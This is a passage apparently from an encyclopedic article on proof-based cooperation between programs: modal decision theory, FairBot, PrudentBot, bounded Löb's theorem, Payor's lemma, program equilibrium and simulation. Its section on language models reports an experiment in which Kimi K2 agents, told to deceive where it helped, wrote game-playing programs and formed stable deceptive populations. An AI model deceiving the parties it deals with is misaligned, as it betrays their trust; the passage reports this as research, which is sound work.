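| 3 | one box yields $1,000,000 | one | $0 |
| 4 and later | none | default | $1,000 or $0 |

At world 1 the predictor still predicts that the agent will take one box, because it did so at world 0, and the agent takes both boxes and collects the money in each. From world 2 onwards, world 1 is a counterexample to the claim that the agent takes one box, so the predictor leaves the million-dollar box empty. By world 4 every implication that the agent could use has a counterexample, and it falls back on its default. It gets $1,000 if the default is to take both boxes and nothing if the default is to take one.

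Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff found a pair of problems such that no modal decision theory, however strong its axioms, succeeds in both. In each problem the agent chooses between two actions, a and b. The outcome is good in the first problem if PA proves that the agent takes a, and in the second if PA proves that the agent takes b. A program that always takes a succeeds in the first, and one that always takes b succeeds in the second.

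This happens because a modal decision theory refers to its problem only inside boxes, and at world 0 every box is true whatever it contains. An agent using the theory therefore takes the same action at world 0 in both problems. If that action is a, world 0 is a counterexample to "the agent takes b", so PA cannot prove this statement in the second problem, and the outcome there is bad. If the action is b, PA likewise cannot prove "the agent takes a" in the first problem, and the outcome there is bad. Even an agent that has identified exactly which problem it faces cannot make its good behaviour provable to a predictor that uses PA.

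A modal agent can do badly even when it does not know that it lacks the relevant proofs, as Fallenstein showed with a variant of the five-and-ten problem. Action 2 always leads to the middle outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst. PA does not prove this, so action 1 would be the better choice. But the agent takes action 1 only at world 0, where everything is provable and action 1 therefore leads to the worst outcome. PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome, and the agent takes action 2.

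As in the Troll Bridge problem, the agent's flaw is that it judges an action by the strange circumstances in which it would take that action. Fallenstein objects that nothing alerts the agent to this flaw, since PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, which is normally the sign that proof-based reasoning can be trusted.

Other agents can also exploit their ability to reason about this one. In their study of modal agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with a program that always defects. To do well against TrollBot, an agent must sacrifice utility against that program. More generally, they state that for any two modal agents that do not behave identically, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So no modal agent does at least as well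 as every other against all opponents.

In ordinary modal UDT, later proof searches cannot rely on the consistency of the theory used in earlier ones. An "escalating" version gives each search a theory that proves the previous search's theory consistent, but this does not remove the difficulty. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that a predictor with a much stronger theory than PA may still be unable to predict what this agent does, and that a program that always takes the same action can then do better than the agent.

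## Agents that know each other's programs: simulation and its regress

A program that has its opponent's source code could predict the opponent by running it. This stops working when the opponent uses the same method. Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit these programs, where C means cooperate and D means defect:

```
def A(opponent):
    return "C" if opponent(A) == "C" else "D"

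def B(opponent):
    return "C" if opponent(B) == "C" else "D"
```

A(B) runs B(A), which runs A(B), and so on. Each run waits for the result of the next, so none ever returns. Barasz and colleagues describe simulation as a strategy that seems natural but leads to this infinite regress.

A time limit makes the programs halt but doesn't produce cooperation. Suppose each program defects if its simulation takes more than a million steps. The simulated opponent runs its own simulation and needs more than a million steps to reach its own time limit. The outer simulation therefore times out first, and both programs defect. If they cooperated after a timeout instead, an opponent could run past the limit and then defect.

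### What a bounded proof search can miss

A proof search avoids the regress because it never runs the opponent. The following program looks for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates:

```
def DupocBot(opponent):             # "defect unless proof of cooperation"
    for s in all_strings_up_to(k):
        if s is a valid proof of "opponent(DupocBot) = C":
            return "C"
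    return "D"
```

Like Slepnev's agent, DupocBot inspects only finitely many strings, and the opponent's code appears only as quoted text in the statement DupocBot tries to prove. It therefore halts even against an opponent that runs forever, whereas program A would never return. Two copies of DupocBot also halt, and Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate if k is large enough.

The search can still miss true statements about the opponent. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when the two meet. They used PA with an extra axiom about the names of the two actions, chosen so that exchanging C and D turns any proof into another proof of the same length.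 The exchange also turns DupocBot's search into CupodBot's, so the two searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect because it had proved that DupocBot defects. This is impossible if the theory is sound, so both searches fail, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The statements they were trying to prove are therefore both true, but for every k, neither has a proof of k symbols or fewer.

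CupodBot cooperates only because its search fails. To predict this, DupocBot would need to prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs up to that length finds nothing. As in Newcomb's problem, checking every string would prove this, but the proof would be far longer than k symbols.

In some pairings, nobody knows whether a shorter proof exists. For example, one program searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if a proof of that failure fits within k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues showed that such a proof would let the theory prove, in about k symbols, that it has no contradiction of about that length. Whether this is possible is an open question. Two of the 36 outcomes in their main table, which pairs eight programs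 with each other and with themselves, depend on the same question. They checked their results in the proof-checking language Lean.

### What common knowledge of algorithms requires

"Common knowledge of algorithms" combines four conditions:

- Each agent has the other's complete source code.
- Each knows the payoffs.
- Each knows that the other has the same information.
- Neither uses random numbers that the other cannot see.

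If an agent sees only part of its opponent's code, or only how the opponent behaves in a few tests, the opponent's owner can replace a cooperative program with one that looks the same but defects. The agent still cooperates, and the owner gets 3 instead of 2. Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If both players can always substitute an indistinguishable program that takes whatever action they like, reading code adds nothing. Leaving aside players who randomise, the stable outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, which are the outcomes where no player gains by changing only their own action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only one is mutual defection.

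An agent that doesn't know its own payoffs cannot prove which utility an action leads to. If it doesn't know the opponent's payoffs, it may be unable to predict what the opponent will do. For example, if a seller's program accepts any price above a minimum stored in a private file, a buyer who has read the whole program still can't prove that it will accept $60.

Each agent must also be able to read the other's code. If B can read A's code but A cannot read B's, A takes the same action whatever program B's owner submits. B's owner then does best with a program that always defects, and A's owner, expecting this, chooses defection too. Even when both agents have each other's code, A must know that B has A's code, or A cannot prove how B's action depends on A's. In the proof-based setting, both agents get this information from the world program, which they can read and which shows what each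 agent receives as input.

Hidden random numbers limit what an agent can predict. If B cooperates whenever a private random number is below 0.9, A cannot prove that B will cooperate. If A simulates B with fresh random numbers, the simulated action may differ from the one B takes. But agents often have reason to hide their random numbers. In a game where one player wins if the two actions match and the other wins if they differ, a player whose opponent can predict its random numbers loses every time.

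An early reader of Slepnev's work objected to the whole approach on this ground. The reader argued that players in games usually randomise, so rational agents would keep secret the seeds their programs use to generate random numbers. They would also conceal some of their preferences, which the reader thought a model should treat as data about the agent instead of facts about the world. The reader accepted Slepnev's agent as an illustration of how a deterministic program can choose, but not yet as an improvement on classical game theory. Slepnev agreed that any model without limited information would be useless in practice and said he was trying to solve the simple problems first.

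The objection limits where the theorems apply but does not refute them, because they state their assumptions. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues defend full access to source code as a limiting case of the partial knowledge that interacting agents usually have of each other. They concede that a perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial.

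### Program equilibrium and the copy-matching program

The owners of two such programs are playing a game in which each owner's move is to submit a program. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs that can read each other, where neither owner would gain by submitting a different one.

R. Preston McAfee studied the Prisoner's Dilemma in this form in 1984. In 1987 Ken Binmore suggested that players modelled as programs could exchange their code before a game, although he regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. In 1988 J. V. Howard reached the same solution as McAfee, and Moshe Tennenholtz reached it again in 2004, in the paper that introduced the term "program equilibrium". Tennenholtz also proved that programs can make a wide range of outcomes stable.

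The solution that all three found is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    return "C" if opponent == CliqueBot else "D"   # compares the two texts
```

CliqueBot gets its own text by quining and never runs its opponent, so it always halts. If both owners submit it, each gets 2. An owner who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Access to source code therefore makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't rule out mutual defection. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, because an owner who switches alone still faces defection.

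The cooperative equilibrium depends on both owners submitting exactly the same text. Howard wrote his program in the language BASIC, while McAfee wrote a formula in recursion theory, the mathematical study of computable functions, so the two programs would have defected against each other, as LaVictoire and colleagues point out. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Filan smaller examples in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Cooperation fails if one program contains an extra space, or if it says "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would then have to anticipate every program worth cooperating with.

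Looser tests of an opponent's code are easy to exploit. Filan took part in a tournament in which many entrants wrote programs that cooperated if they found a particular string in the opponent's code. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament in which he thought the winning program defected even though it contained words that other programs searched for.

Researchers therefore want programs that respond to what an opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Oesterheld told Filan that this robustness has no accepted formal definition. It is unclear, for instance, how severely a program should punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

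### Simulation with a random stopping chance

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, showed how programs can simulate each other without an endless regress. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies the result:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return "C"
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
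```

When two copies meet, their simulations of each other may nest, but eventually one run cooperates without starting another simulation. Each outer run then copies the action of the run it called, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The nested simulations take the place of earlier rounds.

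The probability of exactly n nested simulations is (1 − ε)^n × ε, because n runs must continue before one stops, so the expected number is (1 − ε)/ε. This is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01. Each run starts at most one new simulation, so the total work grows in proportion to this expected number.

A larger ε saves time but leaves the program more open to exploitation. Against an opponent that defects with probability q, GroundedFairBot cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)q. With the payoffs used so far, the opponent's expected payoff is

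2 × [1 − (1 − ε)q] + q = 2 − q(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below one half, this is highest when q is 0, so the opponent does best by cooperating. A program that always defects earns 1.2 when ε is 0.1 and 1.02 when ε is 0.01, while one that cooperates earns 2.

GroundedFairBot uses only its opponent's output, so differences in spacing, programming language or the order of conditions don't affect it. It also cooperates with a program that cooperates whenever that program can prove its opponent will cooperate. According to Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), simulation has a practical advantage over proof search, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but another program can still run it. Supporters of simulation also find it less mind-bending than reasoning with Löb's theorem, according to *Math for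 AI safety*.

### Which outcomes simulation can reach

The obvious extension to three players, in which each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, fails when ε is small. The expected number of simulations at depth d is (2(1 − ε))^d, which grows without limit when ε is below one half, and the process may never halt. The probability h that it halts satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h², because a program halts if it simulates neither player or if both of its simulations halt. The relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε), so with ε at 0.01 the programs halt only about 1% of the time.

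In some three-player games, simulating one randomly chosen opponent is enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which copying that opponent's action makes cooperation stable if ε is at most one third. Simulating one opponent is not enough if the players have to punish a particular defector. If player 2 defects in a simulation, the result doesn't show whether player 2 defected first or was responding to a defection by player 3.

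Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds. It then simulates every player in each of those rounds, giving each simulated program the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed. A simulated program therefore always has fewer earlier rounds to simulate than the program that runs it, so the process halts. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store results, three players need only three distinct simulations per round, or about 297 in total on average when ε is 0.01. Without stored results, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs halt with probability 1.

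If these programs share random numbers, they can stabilize any combination of average payoffs that the players can reach together, provided each player gets more than the others could limit them to. This almost matches Tennenholtz's result for programs that compare each other's text.

Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot reach all of these outcomes, as a game between three pirates shows. They have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves the cooperators nothing. At most two pirates can do this, and pirate 1 has priority. If two pirates hire a lawyer, each of the three gets 9, whatever the third does.

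Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. The program can arrange this so that the other pirates each detect it in their simulations with probability 3/4, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 actually does. If they respond by hiring a lawyer, both do so only 9/16 of the time. Otherwise pirate 1 averages 13, from a 3/4 chance of 14 and a 1/4 chance of 10. Overall, pirate 1 expects

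9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 still expects about 10.66. With shared random numbers, pirates 2 and 3 see the same simulated history and can hire lawyers together. Without them, Cooper and colleagues proved that no programs that use each other's code only by running it can make full cooperation stable in this game, under a mild condition on when the programs halt.

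Simulating an opponent more than once sometimes helps. In a trust game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives $6 and either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 1 sends the money only if a simulation of player 2 returns the $4. If player 2 keeps everything with probability q, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which reaches $2.25 when q is 1/4, compared with $2 for always returning the $4. If player 1 instead requires player 2 to return the $4 in two independent simulations, the expected payoff becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2. Player 2 can then submit a program that always returns the $4 and never simulates player 1, so there is no regress.

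### Language models that read programs

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 replaced proof search and simulation with language models that interpret an opponent's code or strategy. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand strategic programs. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and still 84.2% of the time when the researchers replaced nearly all names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that use random numbers. This test is much easier than predicting a program that reads its opponent, because the opponent was always the same simple program and no regress could arise.

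In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. Each of the ten runs had ten rounds of programming, and in every round the programs played ten turns of a game. Before rewriting its program, an agent saw its opponent's previous code and the results so far. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

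The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple versions of tit for tat, which respond to past moves. They still used the opponent's code when writing new programs. In rounds two to ten, another model classified only 9.9% of the new programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The researchers then calculated which types of agent would spread if more successful types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both deceptive and non-deceptive agents could form stable populations. In a second game, in which players compete for coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over. Tit for tat can support cooperation in repeated games without access to code, so these results are weak evidence about a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

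Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had a model read an opponent's code and write the best response to it, then revise that response using the payoffs and tests of whether the code ran. The method solved several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food on a grid. It avoids the regress because the opponent's code stays fixed while the model writes its response.

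*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with short documents in plain language. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally or takes all of it. A language model makes this decision by reading the other player's document and then applying the dictator's. Each of nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including itself, and Claude Opus 4.6 made the resulting 81 decisions. Two other models made the same decision in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases. Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it, scored highest with 59.06 points. A strategy that always shares scored 48.08, and one that always takes came last with 40.43. The ranking depends on the nine strategies Glass chose, most of which share with Mirror.

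The regress returns when Mirror meets itself. "Both share" and "both take" each satisfy the rule, and expanding the rule any finite number of times doesn't determine which one occurs. The model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the model's disposition because the strategy doesn't require it. Two programs that search for proofs of each other's cooperation also have two consistent outcomes, but in their case Löb's theorem determines which one occurs.

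## Cooperation through Löb's theorem

In 2010 Slepnev posed two puzzles about programs that search for proofs about themselves. The first concerns a single program that knows its own source code:

```
def main():
    for n in 1, 2, 3:
        if some proof of at most N symbols shows "main() == n":
            return n
    return 0
```

When N is very large, main() might find a proof that it returns 1 and then return 1, or it might find no proof and return 0. Some readers expected 0, since the program seems to need its own output before it can compute it.

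The program returns 1. Let S be the statement "main() returns 1". If S has a proof within the limit, the program finds it and returns 1, which makes S true. This follows from the code, so PA proves that if S is provable, then S. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S, and the program finds that proof. The same reasoning doesn't work for 2, because the program returns 2 only if its search for a proof of S has failed, and that failure doesn't follow directly from the code.

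The usual form of Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but main() only checks proofs up to length N. Slepnev's solution in *AI cooperation in practice*, posted under his forum name, Cousin it, therefore repeats the theorem's proof with explicit limits. It uses a sentence that means "if this sentence has a proof of at most n symbols, then main() returns 1", with n well below N. The crucial step is to show that this sentence itself has a proof of at most n symbols when n is large enough. This works because the proof contains n only as a numeral, and even a billion takes only ten digits to write.

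The second puzzle is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs, A and B, which know their own and each other's code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that A and B return the same action, and defects otherwise. They may use different formal theories and different limits on proof length. Slepnev intended this as an exact version of Yudkowsky's proposal to cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do.

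Let S now be "A and B return the same action", and let "provable" mean "provable in both theories". If S is provable, both programs find proofs and cooperate, so S is true. Both theories can prove this implication from the code, so by the same argument as before, both prove S and the programs cooperate.

S is also true when both programs defect. If B always defects, a program that cooperated exactly when S was *true* would have no consistent action, because cooperating would make S false and defecting would make it true. Requiring a proof of S removes the paradox. A sound theory can't prove S here, because A would then cooperate and make S false. So A defects, and S is true but has no proof.

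### FairBot

A simpler agent, FairBot, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the first proof that two FairBots cooperate. Their version of the proof does not assume that the two programs share any code. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

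1. □B implies A, and □A implies B. This is the definition of FairBot.
2. (□A and □B) implies (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) implies (□A and □B), since a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) implies (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Mutual defection would also fit the two definitions, but no similar argument leads to it. PA would have to prove that if it proves that both programs defect, then they do defect. This implication could fail if PA also proved that they cooperate, and PA can't rule that out because it can't prove its own consistency. The programs end up cooperating because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

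Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in theories that contradict each other. One might use PA plus "PA is consistent" and the other PA plus "PA is inconsistent". Both theories include PA, which proves everything the argument needs.

### PrudentBot and the stronger theory

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, though some readers might consider it a virtue. They argue that many things nobody would call a partner behave like CooperateBot. Their facetious example is a person with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect friends. The virus could "defect" by mutating into something that puts the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. Cooperating with the virus would mean going out and spreading it, which few people feel obliged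 to do.

PrudentBot corrects the fault. It cooperates if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets the condition, but only because PrudentBot checks it in PA+1 instead of PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't rule out such a proof, since an inconsistent PA would prove everything. PA+1 can rule it out because it has the axiom that PA is consistent, and a proof that DefectBot cooperates would contradict the obvious proof that it defects.

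In the chain of worlds from provability logic, FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot at world 0, where everything counts as provable, and defects against it from world 1 onwards. We can ignore world 0 when reasoning in PA+1, but not when reasoning in PA.

PrudentBot also cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 and defects from world 1 onwards. If it used PA for both conditions, it could not prove that its copy defects against DefectBot, and two PrudentBots would defect against each other. With PA+1 for the second condition, that condition holds whenever PrudentBot meets FairBot or another PrudentBot. Each program therefore cooperates if and only if PA proves that the other does, so the five-line argument for FairBot applies again.

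The table gives the outcome for each pairing, with the payoff of the program on the left first.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | both cooperate (2, 2) | both cooperate (2, 2) | both cooperate (2, 2) | both defect (1, 1) |
| PrudentBot | both cooperate (2, 2) | both cooperate (2, 2) | PrudentBot defects (3, 0) | both defect (1, 1) |

Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent that cooperates with FairBot can treat CooperateBot differently only if it tests how its opponent acts toward some other agent, such as DefectBot. Suppose an agent considers only what its opponent does to it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. CooperateBot also provably cooperates, so the agent cannot tell the two apart and has to treat them alike.

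PrudentBot still misses some chances to cooperate. WaitFairBot is a FairBot that defects at the first K + 1 worlds and bases its later actions on what its opponent does from world K onwards. While it waits, it behaves like DefectBot. If K is large enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, such as PrudentBot, has settled on defection before the wait ends, so WaitFairBot keeps defecting too.

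### Searches of limited length

FairBot and PrudentBot depend on whether a proof of any length exists, which no real computer can determine in general. A program that only searches proofs up to length k can miss a longer one. For example, FairBot defects even against CooperateBot if the proof that CooperateBot cooperates, though short, is longer than k.

In 2012 Slepnev drafted a bounded version of the result. It rests on a form of Löb's theorem with a computable function L. Suppose a theory proves, in at most N symbols, that if S has a proof of at most L(N) symbols, then S. The theory then proves S. Slepnev used this to define a class of programs for each N, with two requirements for membership:

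- The program never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.
- The theory proves, in at most N symbols, that the program cooperates with any opponent whenever a proof that the two return the same action exists within a certain larger limit.

Any two members of the class cooperate. They also form a program equilibrium, because an owner could gain only by submitting a program that defects against a cooperator, and the first requirement rules that out. Members can differ in coding style, comments and even proof search.

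*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem that covers all large limits on proof length at once. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and suppose a theory proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, there is a threshold such that the theory proves that p(k) holds for every k above it. Under realistic assumptions about how efficiently the theory can describe its own proofs, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

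FairBot with limit k is the same program as DupocBot in the previous section. Let p(k) be the statement that two copies of it cooperate, and let f(k) = k. The code guarantees that □ₖp(k) implies p(k), so by Critch's theorem the copies cooperate for every large enough k. The proof fits within the limit because a single proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, and even 10^100 has only 333 binary digits.

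Critch extended this to pairs of different programs with different limits. He calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever it can prove, within a limit of k plus an allowance G, that its opponent will cooperate. G grows with the length of the opponent's code because proofs about longer programs are longer. For a suitable G, any two G-fair programs cooperate once both their limits exceed some threshold.

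Nobody has calculated this threshold for a specific proof system. *Math for AI safety* lists the calculation as an open problem. It suggests starting with a weak system and recording the smallest k at which two simple programs cooperate. Programmers could use a polynomial bound on the length of Löbian proofs, with explicit constants, to decide how long a search to allow.

Searching through all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order, so a programmer could put the proof of mutual cooperation first in the list, and both programs would finish almost at once. A reader of Slepnev's puzzles had similarly suggested that each program could give its opponent a proof, which the opponent would only have to check. Duclaux and colleagues have since used Lean to check the proof that two DupocBots cooperate.

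It is less clear how much of the theory carries over to bounded programs. Barasz and colleagues expected all of their theorems to carry over with the right parameters. Critch, Dennis and Russell were less sure, and in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) they listed whether a bounded PrudentBot exists as an open problem.

### Programs that cooperate by default

CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, seems friendlier than DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. If CupodBot's theory is sound, it defects only against programs that defect against it, so it never exploits anyone. One would expect two CupodBots to cooperate with each other and two DupocBots to defect.

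Critch and colleagues proved that if the limit on proof length is large enough, two CupodBots defect against each other and two DupocBots cooperate. Let S be the statement "both CupodBots defect". If S has a proof within the limit, both programs find it and defect, so S is true. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that S has such a proof. The argument for DupocBot is the same with the two actions exchanged. In both cases the programs take the action that requires a proof, because a proof that they both take it would cause them to take it.

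Critch and colleagues put the DupocBot question to about 100 graduate students and faculty members in computer science, who had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% of them wrongly expected the search to fail and the programs to defect. They usually reasoned that one program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. The self-referential sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem makes this regress unnecessary.

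The limit on proof length matters here too. With a limit of 10 symbols, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

Other programs look for proofs of conditional statements. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It cooperates with its own copy and with DupocBot. CIMCIC's condition closely resembles an action-outcome implication. It also has something like a built-in chicken rule, because if it proved that it would not cooperate, the implication would follow and it would cooperate. The mirror image, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It ends in mutual defection with its own copy and with CupodBot.

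The results can hold even when an agent is uncertain what its opponent will do. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If two copies search long enough for a proof, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random numbers are independent. Both values are about 0.90 when q is 0.95.

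### Payor's lemma

In 2023 researchers found a shorter way to prove cooperation, using a lemma by James Payor. The lemma states that if PA proves "□(□x implies x) implies x", then PA proves x. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then "□x implies x" means that the group is trustworthy, in that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. The lemma's assumption is that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy.

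The proof has six lines:

1. x implies (□x implies x). A true statement follows from anything.
2. □x implies □(□x implies x), from line 1.
3. □(□x implies x) implies x, by assumption.
4. □x implies x, from lines 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x implies x), because PA can check its proof of line 4. The group has verified that it is trustworthy.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5. The group cooperates.

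A comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives an even shorter argument using worlds. Suppose x is false at some world. By the assumption, □(□x implies x) is false there too, so at some lower world □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at that lower world, the same reasoning gives a still lower world where x is false. This contradicts □x being true at the first lower world.

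In the same post, Critch applied the lemma to three agents. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that everyone would cooperate if everyone's cooperation were provable. Together these rules satisfy the lemma's assumption, so all three cooperate. Three agents that each wait for a proof that the other two cooperate, as FairBot does, would also cooperate. But the proof of this is longer, because it involves what one agent can prove about what a second can prove about the third.

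*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* gives five related designs. In the simplest one that needs no extra assumptions, B is an ordinary FairBot and A cooperates if it proves "if my cooperation is provable, B cooperates". A can prove this directly from B's code, so it cooperates. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so A's cooperation is provable and B cooperates as well. Members of larger groups can rely on a shared process that acts once it proves that everyone will cooperate if its action is provable. This simplifies the proof but gives a manipulator a single target.

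With these methods, a proof of group cooperation takes about six lines by Critch's count, compared with about 18 if one first proves Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma also needs no specially constructed self-referential sentence. According to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, it needs only two of the three rules for the box. It does not need the rule that if something is provable, PA can prove that it is provable, so it holds in many logics where Löb's theorem fails.

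These posts depart from Löb's theorem less than their titles suggest. The post with the five designs ends by acknowledging that their core mechanism resembles Löb's theorem, and then derives the theorem by the same method. The lemma also doesn't remove the need for consistency assumptions. A program that cooperates if it proves "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates" defects against DefectBot, but PA can't prove that it does. A PrudentBot built this way would face the same obstacle as the original. The lemma may be more useful for reasoning with probabilities, where Löb's theorem doesn't carry over.

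### Proofs and real agents

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, whereas people can read each other only slightly. Even the bounded versions of the programs might need impossibly long computations. Governments and companies may be closer to the model, but the authors don't think applying the theorems to them would be straightforward either. They claim to have shown only that a better decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.

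A critic on LessWrong objected that the mathematics leads to the wrong advice about people. In the critic's example, Alice cooperates if she knows that you will cooperate and otherwise defects, while Bob defects if he knows that you will defect and otherwise cooperates. If they are programs that search long enough for proofs, two Alices cooperate with each other and two Bobs defect. The critic accepted this, but thought that anyone would rather face Bob, and that two people like Bob would be far more likely to cooperate than two people like Alice.

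The critic is probably right about people, and the theorems don't contradict this, because they apply when each side can work out what the other will do. People seldom know that for certain, so they resemble programs whose searches are too short to find anything. Such programs fall back on their defaults, so two CupodBots with a very small limit cooperate, and two DupocBots with a very small limit defect. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to become more like DupocBot first, since an institution that cooperates only because it doesn't understand its counterpart may start to defect once it does.

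They also describe how two institutions could use the result. Each adopts policies of cooperating once it knows that the other will, and each inspects the other's rules, culture and staff. The institutions then sign a document in which they predict that both will cooperate and cite the inspections as evidence that the prediction will fulfil itself. The document is not a contract and cannot be enforced, so the inspections have to establish that each institution would act on the prediction.

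Critch and colleagues respond to the worry that only formal provers could behave this way by listing what the argument requires of an agent's reasoning. The agent must be able to represent numbers and computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about such derivations and the resources they require. Critch and colleagues expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities. To cooperate this way, an agent also needs a rule to cooperate once it has the proof, and its opponent must be able to verify that rule.

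### No utilities in the code

None of these programs compares utilities. FairBot's code doesn't contain the payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and FairBot would cooperate with its copy even if mutual cooperation lowered each player's utility by 100. The programmer chooses cooperation as the statement to prove, and Löb's theorem only ensures that the proof exists. The theorem applies equally to bad outcomes, which is why two CupodBots get 1 each when they could have had 2.

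Payor's lemma has the same limitation. *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that Critch's group strategy is a fixed rule for a known game and needs someone to define "cooperation" beforehand. A commenter there warned that acting on a belief because doing so would make it true is harmful fatalism if the outcome is bad.

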